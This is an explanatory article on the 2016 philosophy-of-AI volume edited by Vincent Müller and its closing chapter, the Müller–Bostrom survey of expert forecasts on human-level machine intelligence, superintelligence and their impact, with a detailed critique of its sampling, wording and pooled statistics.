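# Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence (2016) and the Müller–Bostrom survey of expert opinion

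## The book and the origin of its survey chapter

*Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of 33 chapters on the philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller edited it, and Springer published it in June 2016 in the Synthese Library, a series on logic, epistemology and the philosophy of science. In the last chapter, Müller and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom report a survey they ran in 2012–13. They asked 170 respondents when machines would match people in most professions, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and whether humanity would be better or worse off. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would match people in most professions by about 2040 to 2050.

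The book grew out of the second Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI), which Müller organised in Oxford in September 2013. He was then a research fellow at Oxford and also worked at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, the city where he had held the first PT-AI conference in 2011. According to Müller's editorial note, authors submitted 103 extended abstracts, at least two referees read each one double-blind, and 34 were accepted for the programme. In a second round, all the authors, including some whom Müller had invited, openly reviewed and discussed one another's full papers. Nine more papers did not get through this round, which left 27 submitted papers, three from invited speakers and three from other invited authors. The publisher's review led to further revisions, and Müller signed the note in June 2015.

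The abstracts were refereed blind, and the full papers had open review by fellow contributors. This is a normal way to make a conference volume, but the book's editor was also one of the survey chapter's two authors.

### Mostly a book about minds and computation

After Müller's introduction, the chapters fall into five parts: Computing (six chapters), Information (four), Cognition and Reasoning (twelve), Embodied Cognition (six) and Ethics (four). Most of the book is about subjects other than AI risk. Gualtiero Piccinini writes on the computational theory of cognition. Yoshihiro Maruyama discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment about a person who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. Madeleine Ransom denies that emotions solve the frame problem, roughly the problem of how a reasoner can tell which facts matter without checking all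 of them. The part on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting in the world, covers subjects ranging from developmental robotics to Heidegger. Ethics comes last and takes up fewer than 60 of the 572 pages, 19 of which are the survey.

Müller explains the mixture in his introduction, *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (2016). Until the 1980s, he writes, researchers tended to see AI and cognitive science as two sides of one project. Cognitive scientists would find out how natural minds work, and AI engineers would test their hypotheses by building systems based on them. The thesis that cognition is computation over symbols linked the two fields, because a scientist could discover the computation in people and an engineer could then run it on a machine. Critics have since attacked every part of that picture. Cognitive scientists have moved towards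 embodied and dynamic theories, while AI has developed separately and produced better products. Müller attributes this progress to more computing power, steady work on better algorithms and a focus on narrower problems. As of February 2015, he saw no "massive new deep insight" behind it.

The other change Müller describes is in ethics. "Small ethics" covers AI's effects on areas such as surveillance, jobs, weapons and care. "Big ethics" concerns AI's possible very large impact on society and humankind, which academics had only recently started to discuss. Müller cites the survey at the end of the volume as evidence that the big questions are worth asking now, provided one believes its results. He also expects speculation about the future of AI to force philosophers back to the classical topics, which is why he included a poll about AI timelines in a book about the theory of mind.

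### Russell on bounded optimality

One of those classical topics is what intelligence is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a keynote speaker at the 2013 conference, addresses it in *Rationality and Intelligence*, the chapter that opens the part on computing and updates a 1997 article. Russell wants a notion of intelligence precise enough for researchers to build on one another's results. The long-standing candidate was rational agency, the idea that an intelligent system does the rational thing. He moves from that idea in a series of steps to bounded optimality.

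*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), an earlier technical paper by Russell and Devika Subramanian, lays out the steps most clearly. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. No such agent exists outside trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that was right when it began to think, but a chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long over a move. Another standard requires the agent to choose its computations optimally too, but making that choice also takes computation and is often harder than solving the original problem.

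Russell and Subramanian's way out is to stop grading actions and grade programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that program l earns when it runs on machine M in a set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

A finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do best. The standard is always attainable, by definition, though finding the program may be very hard. (The authors joke that they are not yet ready to announce the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.)

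A small example from the same paper shows how the standard works. An agent has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for one worth 0.7. The agent must act when a deadline arrives, using the best answer it has by then. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the best program runs the third rule. If it is 6 seconds away, the best program runs the second. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the third rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The second rule finishes in time with probability 0.5 and scores 0.25. Running all three in order of length also scores 0.25, and no other order does better. The rule with the best answer is therefore not the best choice here,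 and the optimal program depends on the machine's speed and the deadlines it faces.

Russell explained the philosophical point behind this in an interview, *Defining Intelligence* (2017). He said it makes no sense to ask what an agent should do when it cannot possibly calculate the answer, and that one can only ask how to configure the agent to do best on average.

### Scheutz and Brundage on responsibility

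The ethics part begins with Matthias Scheutz's *The Need for Moral Competency in Autonomous Agent Architectures*, which argues that moral competence belongs in an autonomous agent's architecture, the design that governs how the agent gets from perception to action.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, complains that studies of AI's social impact examine one application at a time and offer little to researchers who work on anything else. He draws on the literature on "responsible innovation", which scholars had developed for fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering, and asks AI researchers to make three habits part of their ordinary work. They should consider the social consequences of their design choices. They should reflect on how they divide their effort between theory and application,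 and on which applications they choose. And they should talk with the public to learn what people want from AI and to tell them what they need to know about it.

Brundage gives examples of this in a workshop paper, *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (2015). One design choice with social consequences is whether to build systems that complement human workers or resemble them. Some economists favour complementary systems because they expect fairer outcomes, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that certain jobs call for broadly human-like machines. On applications, many people see an urgent need for AI in elderly care and want to keep it out of decisions to use deadly force. For public engagement, Brundage recommends methods like the consensus conference, in which lay citizens and experts debate a technology together. The Danish Board of Technology has arranged such conferences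 for decades.

Brundage noted that human-level AI in 20 years might call for different policies on education and welfare than human-level AI in 80 years. Nobody knew which to plan for, but he cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, not yet published in full, as a sign that the matter might be urgent.

### The survey's vocabulary

Müller and Bostrom both gave the Future of Humanity Institute as their affiliation in the survey. Bostrom founded this Oxford research centre in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival. It closed in 2024. The institute's interests shaped how Müller and Bostrom (2016) framed their question in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

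Müller and Bostrom treat "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mainly as the label of a small minority of researchers who want to pursue general AI directly, with the usual technical methods, while most of the field works on specific problems. An AGI would be a machine with broad ability at a roughly human level. Following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, they define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An "intelligence explosion" is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. People build a machine about as able as themselves, and each machine then builds a more able one, so that ability rises well past the human level, perhaps at an accelerating rate.

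"Existential catastrophe" is the least precise of the terms. It appears in the questionnaire only in brackets, to explain "extremely bad", the worst of five possible outcomes, and respondents got no definition. In his other work, Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A respondent who had never read Bostrom may well have taken the phrase to mean only human extinction.

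Müller and Bostrom coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the machines whose arrival they asked about, and defined it as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could therefore answer without a theory of what intelligence is, the question that occupies Russell.

### Earlier polls, and why the authors wanted another

Some people worried that superintelligent machines would arrive within decades, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, and their stated aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts. They had modest hopes for the forecasts themselves. They note that predictions about AI have a poor record, and that the predicted date tends to be about 25 years away, whenever the prediction is made.

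In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published an earlier poll, taken the year before, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they can hardly be percentages of everyone who answered. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, counts 63 respondents in *Michie and overoptimism*, which suggests that the figures are numbers of people. If so, about four in ten expected to wait more than fifty years, and the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Because there were only five options, someone who thought 35 years likely may have rounded up to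 fifty.

Michie's respondents also considered the risk that intelligent machines might one day take over human affairs, a worry that predates Bostrom's generation. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Yet according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, most respondents thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

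The most pessimistic forecasts for AI came from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006 that marked fifty years since the field's founding workshop there. The audience, which included the surviving participants of 1956, voted with wireless devices. Nobody had published the results, so Müller, who had taken part, and Bostrom obtained them from the organisers. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Another question that day asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 said within fifty years or already. The two groups of voters may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that the wording explains much of it, because simulating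 "every other aspect" of intelligence is a very demanding standard.

Enthusiasts gave much earlier dates. For *How long until human-level AI* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for AI handling third-grade schoolwork, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) also lists 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Most of the 21 were active AI researchers, but AI Impacts cautions that people who go to such a conference probably do so because they expect human-level AI soon.

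Bostrom had already run a poll in 2011, when he and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute, collected 35 anonymous answers at the Winter Intelligence Conference, a response rate of 41%. The median dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which announced the results, warned that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

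The earlier polls differ most in who was asked. More than four in five of the Dartmouth voters put full machine intelligence over fifty years away or ruled it out, and three years later the median AGI enthusiast expected a machine to do Nobel-level work by 2045. The questions were different too, so nobody could say how much of the gap was real disagreement. This is roughly Müller and Bostrom's case for a new survey. The earlier polls had small samples from particular groups, and some had problems of method. Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups and kept the wording close to that of earlier polls so that readers could compare answers across the years. They also hoped someone would later repeat the exact questionnaire.

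### From questionnaire to chapter

The questionnaire is dated September 2012. The first invitations went out that November, and the last group received theirs in May 2013. According to the letter, Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, and *Superintelligence* included them when it came out in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence: A poll among experts* (2014), a three-page version, appeared in the newsletter *AI Matters* the same year. By the time the full chapter was published in June 2016, the results had been public for two years and the answers were at least three years old.

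Some citations place the chapter in volume 377 of the Synthese Library, the number in the uncorrected proofs, but Springer lists the book as volume 376. A more serious error is to mistake the survey for a recent poll, which readers may do because the chapter was posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. The arXiv version has the same text and the same 170 responses, which date from 2012 and 2013, about nine years before the release of ChatGPT.

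## What the survey asked and what the experts answered

The survey was a single web page with one definition, four questions about the future of AI, three about the respondent and a box for comments. Müller and Bostrom kept it short so that more people would answer. The four questions about AI all depend on the definition of HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions" at least as well as a typical person.

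### What counts as HLMI

Müller and Bostrom based the definition on behaviour partly because it is unclear whether a single scale can measure intelligence. They avoided "human-level intelligence", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also wanted a new term, since words already in use, such as "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence", might have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. (One expert still wrote back to object that they could not say what a typical human is, but answered in the end.)

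In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The two can differ widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers 155.5 million American jobs in about 830 occupations. Home health and personal care aides hold 4.3 million of those jobs and farm labour contractors hold 310, yet each group counts as one occupation. A machine could therefore master more than half of the occupations on the list and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

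The answer also depends on how finely one divides up work. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, an anonymous respondent pointed out that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it is split into hundreds, such as nuclear fission researcher. The same person asked whether a system built for one profession would qualify, in which case machines might already have reached the target. Another respondent, J. Mark Bishop, read the definition as requiring machines to handle most professions at once. Bishop could not seriously imagine that, and so answered "never" to question 2 and zero to question 3. Müller and Bostrom thought that an HLMI could very likely pass the Turing test. But another anonymous respondent noted that a bundle of narrow programs for medical diagnosis, legal work and so on might meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

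It is also unclear whether the machine needs a body. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition presupposed android robots, since software could plausibly work as an ordinary accountant, doctor or lawyer but not as a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras supposed that physical work did count. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Software without a body could hardly do many more than that, so by a count of jobs it would fall short of "most" however intelligent it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still listed household work among the things general-purpose AI could not do.

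The definition also sets no limit on cost. AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that can match a human at any cost from AI that can do so at a human's cost, and gives the example of a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run. That system would count as HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense, though it would be far too expensive to replace an accountant. Later surveys kept the name but used a much stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

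One respondent may have pictured cheap robots that could do most people's jobs, and another may have pictured expensive software that could do most kinds of desk work. They could give very different dates even if they agreed entirely about the future. Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents what they had in mind.

### Question 1: which research would lead there

The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Müller and Bostrom put this question first so that people would think about what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured a particular approach, such as embodied systems, expected a longer wait. They found no relevant correlation and did not attach much significance to the particular options.

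Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0% each). Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3% and large-scale datasets 35.5%. Nearly a third of respondents (32.5%) expected a contribution from methods then completely unknown, and 17.8% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Only 4.1% chose robotics, which suggests that few respondents were thinking mainly of physical work, although 34.9% ticked embodied systems.

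Neural networks, hardware and data have since driven most of the progress, and they had only just come together when the survey began. AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, was the first to combine a deep network, a huge set of labelled photographs and graphics chips, according to the historian Hsu in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). Alex Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, a month before the first survey invitations went out, and many veteran computer vision researchers were not convinced. Hsu writes that the share of leading papers in that field using neural networks went from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards. Given that background, 39.6% for neural networks looks rather good.

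The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power, better algorithms and data as the three inputs behind progress at the frontier, and attributes most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs. The gains from better algorithms also depend heavily on the other two inputs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from replacing an older type of neural network with the Transformer and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more as computing power grows.

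Respondents who ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets therefore had the right combination, but at most 35.5% can have ticked all three. An anonymous respondent complained that there was no box for machine learning in general. Cognitive science should not be dismissed either, since Hsu credits cognitive scientists in San Diego with reviving neural networks in the 1980s, when most AI researchers had given up on them. The question was also about HLMI, which may still need something that progress so far has not needed.

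The groups gave similar answers to this question, except on whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain in a computer. In the AGI conference group, 46% chose it, compared with 0% in the TOP100 group, the most cited AI authors. So far the TOP100 group has been right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain.

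### Question 2: when HLMI would exist

Question 2 asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. For each probability, they picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". They had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and so ignore possible delays from, say, a major war.

The three answers are points on one cumulative probability curve. Someone who chose 2025, 2045 and 2090 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a 40% chance between 2025 and 2045, a 40% chance between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never.

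Median year for each probability, with the mean in brackets:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI group | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI conference group | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN group | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 group | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| Pooled sample | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

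The abstract puts the 50% date "around 2040-2050", which is the range of the four group medians. The pooled median itself is 2040. (The summary in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* has different dates for the TOP100 group, because it repeats the pooled medians there by mistake.)

The means are much later than the medians because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so all the extreme answers are late. Up to 163 people gave a year for the 50% chance. With 163 answers, changing one from 2100 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years and leave the median the same. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thought, but the mean also reflects the views of some respondents who thought HLMI might well be centuries away.

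Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of all these figures. Two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance, 7 for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Someone who ticked "never" for 90% was saying only that the chance would never get that high, not that HLMI would never exist, and could still give a date for 50%.

Leaving out the "never" answers treats the people who gave them as if they had not replied, although "never" is later than any year on the menu. A median can include these answers because it depends only on their order. With all 170 answers ordered from earliest to latest, the median lies halfway between the 85th and the 86th. For the 50% chance, the median of the 163 dated answers is the 82nd, and adding the 7 "never" answers moves it three and a half places later. For the 90% chance, the median of the 142 dated answers lies halfway between the 71st and the 72nd. Adding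 the 28 "never" answers moves it 14 places later, to a point later than about 60% of the dated answers.

How many years that adds depends on the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data online, but the results page on the PT-AI site now has only a heading and a reference to the chapter. A rough estimate is still possible if we assume that the waits, counted from 2012, follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The published median and mean determine its shape, which implies standard deviations of 155 years at 50% and 431 years at 90%, fairly close to the published 153 and 396. On this curve, counting the "never" answers moves the 50% median from 2040 to about 2042, and the 90% median from 2075 to about 2100.

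This objection therefore applies to the date for 90% but not to the headline date for 50%. Müller and Bostrom conclude that HLMI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" exist by 2075, but one respondent in six did not think the chance would ever reach 90%.

It is hard to tell how many respondents were outright sceptics. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" in question 1, but only 7 ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. More than 20 of the 30 must have either given a year or skipped the item. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. In comments published by PT-AI, Tom Ziemke complained that question 1 had no option for people who simply doubted that anyone would achieve the aim. Some doubters may therefore have ticked the closest option.

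### Question 3: from HLMI to superintelligence

For the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. This standard is much higher than the one for HLMI, because it compares machines with the best human in each profession instead of a typical one. It is still lower than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest.

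The median answers in the pooled sample were 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30. The AGI conference group was the most confident, with 15% and 90%. The PT-AI group gave 10% and 60%, the EETN group 5% and 55%, and the TOP100 group 5% and 50%. Opinions differed widely. For 30 years, the pooled standard deviation was 35 percentage points, and the mean was 62%, well below the median.

Some of the low answers may have little to do with how fast machines would improve. Ziemke thought it odd to make people who did not believe in HLMI assume it would exist, and expected this to make the answers very hard to interpret. Bishop's zero, for example, came from doubt that machines could do most professions at all, but in the averages it looks the same as a forecast of slow progress after HLMI.

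According to the abstract, experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years" after HLMI. This is loosely true of the pooled sample, whose median estimate of the probability was 75%, and only just true of the EETN group. It is not true of the TOP100 group, whose median estimate was 50%.

Müller and Bostrom go further at the end of the chapter and write that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades". They did not ask respondents for that date, but it can be estimated by combining the answers to questions 2 and 3. A respondent who gave the pooled median every time would put the probability of HLMI by 2040 at 0.5 and the probability of superintelligence within 30 years after that at 0.75, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 by 2070. Adding the cases where HLMI arrives after 2040 and still leads to superintelligence by 2070 brings the total to slightly over a half,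 if the probabilities rise in straight lines between the points given. This respondent would therefore think superintelligence about as likely as not by 2070, nearly six decades after the survey began.

### Question 4: good or bad for humanity

For the last question, respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist, and estimated how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run by dividing 100 percentage points among five outcomes. The form showed the running total in red until it reached 100.

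Mean probability of each outcome, in per cent:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Roughly neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | *Both bad outcomes together* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI group | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| AGI conference group | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| EETN group | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| TOP100 group | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
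| Pooled sample | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

The abstract's "about one in three" for a bad or extremely bad outcome comes from the pooled sample's 31%. This figure is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share of them who expected things to go badly. An average of 31% could mean that every respondent put 31% on the two bad outcomes, in which case none of them expected a bad outcome. It could also mean that half put 62% on them and the other half put 0%, in which case half of them did.

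Müller and Bostrom published only means for this question, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. In a small group, a few high answers can produce the whole mean. The TOP100 group's mean of 8% for existential catastrophe comes from 29 answers, and three answers of about 77% would produce it even if the other 26 were zero.

All four groups gave the good outcomes more probability than the bad ones. The pooled figures were 52% and 31%, though the abstract mentions only the bad outcomes. The AGI conference group put more than half of its probability on the two extremes, while the TOP100 group gave the most to "on balance good". Müller and Bostrom describe this as a contrast between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). These labels do not fit very well, since Müller and Bostrom also report that the vast majority of the AGI conference participants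 did technical work.

Müller and Bostrom present these answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although the question was about HLMI. Respondents who thought that machines at the level of a typical worker would be useful but far more capable ones would be dangerous had no way to say so. Those who expected superintelligence soon after HLMI might also have been more likely to include its effects in the "long run" than those who expected a long gap.

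Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected in the comments that the question did not specify what to compare the impact with, and that it assumed a single "impact on humanity" when people differ about what is good and bad. David Davenport, for example, commented that superior machines would more likely than not replace humanity, and called this "probably a good thing", a step in evolution like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. Other respondents would surely have classed the same outcome as an existential catastrophe.

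## Who counted as an expert

Most survey respondents had attended a conference that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Readers could easily miss this in the abstract, which uses the phrase "the best experts" and gives only combined figures for all 170 responses.

### The four groups

The PT-AI group was the 88 participants of Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, who received the questionnaire over a year later, in November 2012. About 15 of them belonged to a workshop on the web and philosophy, and some of these did not reply. Müller and Bostrom describe the group as mostly theory-minded people who do no technical work and are often critical of large claims for easy progress in AI.

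The AGI conference group consisted of 111 people who met in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom hosted the annual AGI conference there and organised a companion conference on AGI's impacts and risks, though only seven people came for the companion conference alone. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later. They describe these participants as committed to the view that AI research should turn from technical details back to general intelligence.

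The other two groups had no such tie to the survey. The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) accepts only published AI researchers and had about 250 members. Müller and Bostrom could not get the members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they wrote to the association's mailing list and could not tell who had answered. For the TOP100 group, they took the most cited AI authors of all years from Microsoft Academic Search, removed those who had died, added names to bring the list back to 100 and looked for e-mail addresses on the web. Counting citations over all years favours people with long careers, and Müller and Bostrom describe this group as senior, older than the average academic and often based in the United States.

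| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of invitations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI group | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI conference group | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| EETN group | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 group | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Pooled sample | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

The 170 answers came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom asked them once but counted their answer in each group. Computer scientists gave 107 of the answers, philosophers 20, and psychologists or cognitive scientists 14. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise at 6.26 on average for technical AI work and 5.85 for the survey's own questions.

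Müller and Bostrom attribute the uneven response rates to acquaintance. The conference participants knew who was writing to them, and most people in the other two groups probably did not. Enthusiasts for AGI might also be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) allows a rough check, because it describes a survey of people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint conference that included the annual AGI meeting. It gives completion rates of 37.5% for the mainstream conferences and 50.6% for the joint one, but the counts printed beside those rates, 119 of 286 and 45 of 120, work out at 41.6% and 37.5%. The prin­ted rates suggest that the AGI group was keener to respond. If the counts are right instead, it was no keener, and acquaintance is the likelier reason for the 65% response rate in Oxford. The comparison is weak, however, because everyone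 counted had already agreed in person to take part.

### The effect of pooling

The two conference groups made up 36% of the people invited and gave 115 of the 170 responses, or 68%. The TOP100 group, the only one chosen for its standing in the field, gave 29, or 17%. These proportions resulted from each group's size and response rate, not from a deliberate weighting of the pooled sample.

This matters most for the question about humanity. The two conference groups put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about 35% on average, and the other two groups at about 20%. The pooled figure therefore changes with the weights:

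| Weighting | Both bad outcomes | Existential catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|
| As published (every answer counts equally) | 31% | 18% |
| Every group counts equally | 28% | 14% |
| Groups count by number invited | 25% | 12% |
| EETN and TOP100 groups only | 20% | 7% |

The third row assumes that nonrespondents would have answered like the rest of their group, and it gives the Greek association nearly half the weight. No row is the correct one, because the four groups were not drawn from a defined population of experts, but "about one in three" is at the high end of the range. Leaving out the conference groups lowers it to one in five and reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by more than half.

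The date for HLMI is less sensitive to the choice of experts. The pooled median date for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the AGI conference group's, and the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. Respondents' preference for round years may partly explain why the pooled date matches the earliest group's. Because a pooled median must lie between the earliest and latest group medians, the AGI conference group probably made the pooled date earlier by at most ten years, which is small compared with the spread of individual answers. The abstract's range of 2040 to 2050 is a fairer summary than the single pooled date.

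Pooling affected the estimate for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI more. The AGI conference group's median was above the pooled median of 75%, and the other three groups' medians were at least 15 points below it.

Bishop, one of the respondents, immediately expressed reservations about the sample in the comments on PT-AI's site, suspecting "an over-optimistic bias" unless it drew broadly on engineers and technologists who work in AI. Scott Alexander made the same complaint in 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, praising a newer survey for not oversampling "experts at weird futurist conferences".

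That is a reasonable description of the sampling but a poor one of the PT-AI group. Its members had attended a philosophy conference where Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, gave a keynote, and their median date of 2048 is close to that of the most cited researchers. Yet they were nearly as worried about the outcome as the AGI conference group, so optimism about progress cannot explain the whole difference between the conference groups and the others on question 4.

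### The people who did not answer

Even perfect weights would not help if the people who replied differed from those who did not. Müller and Bostrom recognised this risk of non-response bias, because anyone who thinks HLMI is unlikely, or a confused idea, has less reason to spend time on a questionnaire about it. Dreyfus refused to take part. In a reply they quote with his permission, he called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

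The invitation may have made sceptics less likely to respond. The questionnaire avoided loaded terms, but the letter to the TOP100 group gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a sceptic could guess the book's direction before opening the form. The letter did ask people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. It also said that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of the 100 did not respond.

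Some sceptics did reply. One anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go "nowhere worthy" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account, and another had "no interest or opinion" about the questions. But we cannot infer from these few comments how many people with similar views ignored the e-mail.

Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal e-mail to answer. They left out the AGI conference group, which they thought was "already biased in the opposite direction", and the EETN group, because they did not know which of its members had replied. Three people answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

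The two TOP100 answers were very early. Müller and Bostrom print only the differences from the group's earlier figures, but the mean and the median both give the same average dates for the pair: 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%. The PT-AI answer is less clear. For the 50% chance, it was 9 years earlier than a group mean of 2092, which gives 2083, but also 55 years later than a group median of 2048, which gives 2103. The differences for the 90% chance also disagree, by four years, and only those for the 10% chance match. A misprint of 55 for 35 would explain the 20-year gap. Müller and Bostrom write that this person expected HLMI earlier than the group's mean, which fits 2083 but not 2103.

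Müller and Bostrom concluded, with a warning about the tiny sample, that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. That is true, but a test with two replies could hardly have found any. Even if two-thirds of the TOP100 non-respondents expected HLMI later than the respondents' median, two people drawn at random from them would both give earlier dates one time in nine. These two were not really a random draw either, since 25 of the 28 people did not respond despite personal pressure, and if contempt for the subject kept people from responding, the most contemptuous were still missing.

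A later survey of machine learning researchers used a better check, comparing respondents with non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents had somewhat lower h-indexes (a measure of a researcher's output and citations) and more often worked in universities, but that these differences were not a major concern. This method uses facts known about everyone invited, so it doesn't require persuading non-respondents to reply. However, it cannot show whether two researchers with the same record hold different opinions, which was the worry in Dreyfus's case.

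### Etzioni's poll and the reply

The sample became the subject of a public dispute in September 2016, when Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. He attacked Bostrom's use of the survey, complaining that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions and did not account for his reliance on data collected in Greece. Etzioni wanted to hear from leading researchers instead.

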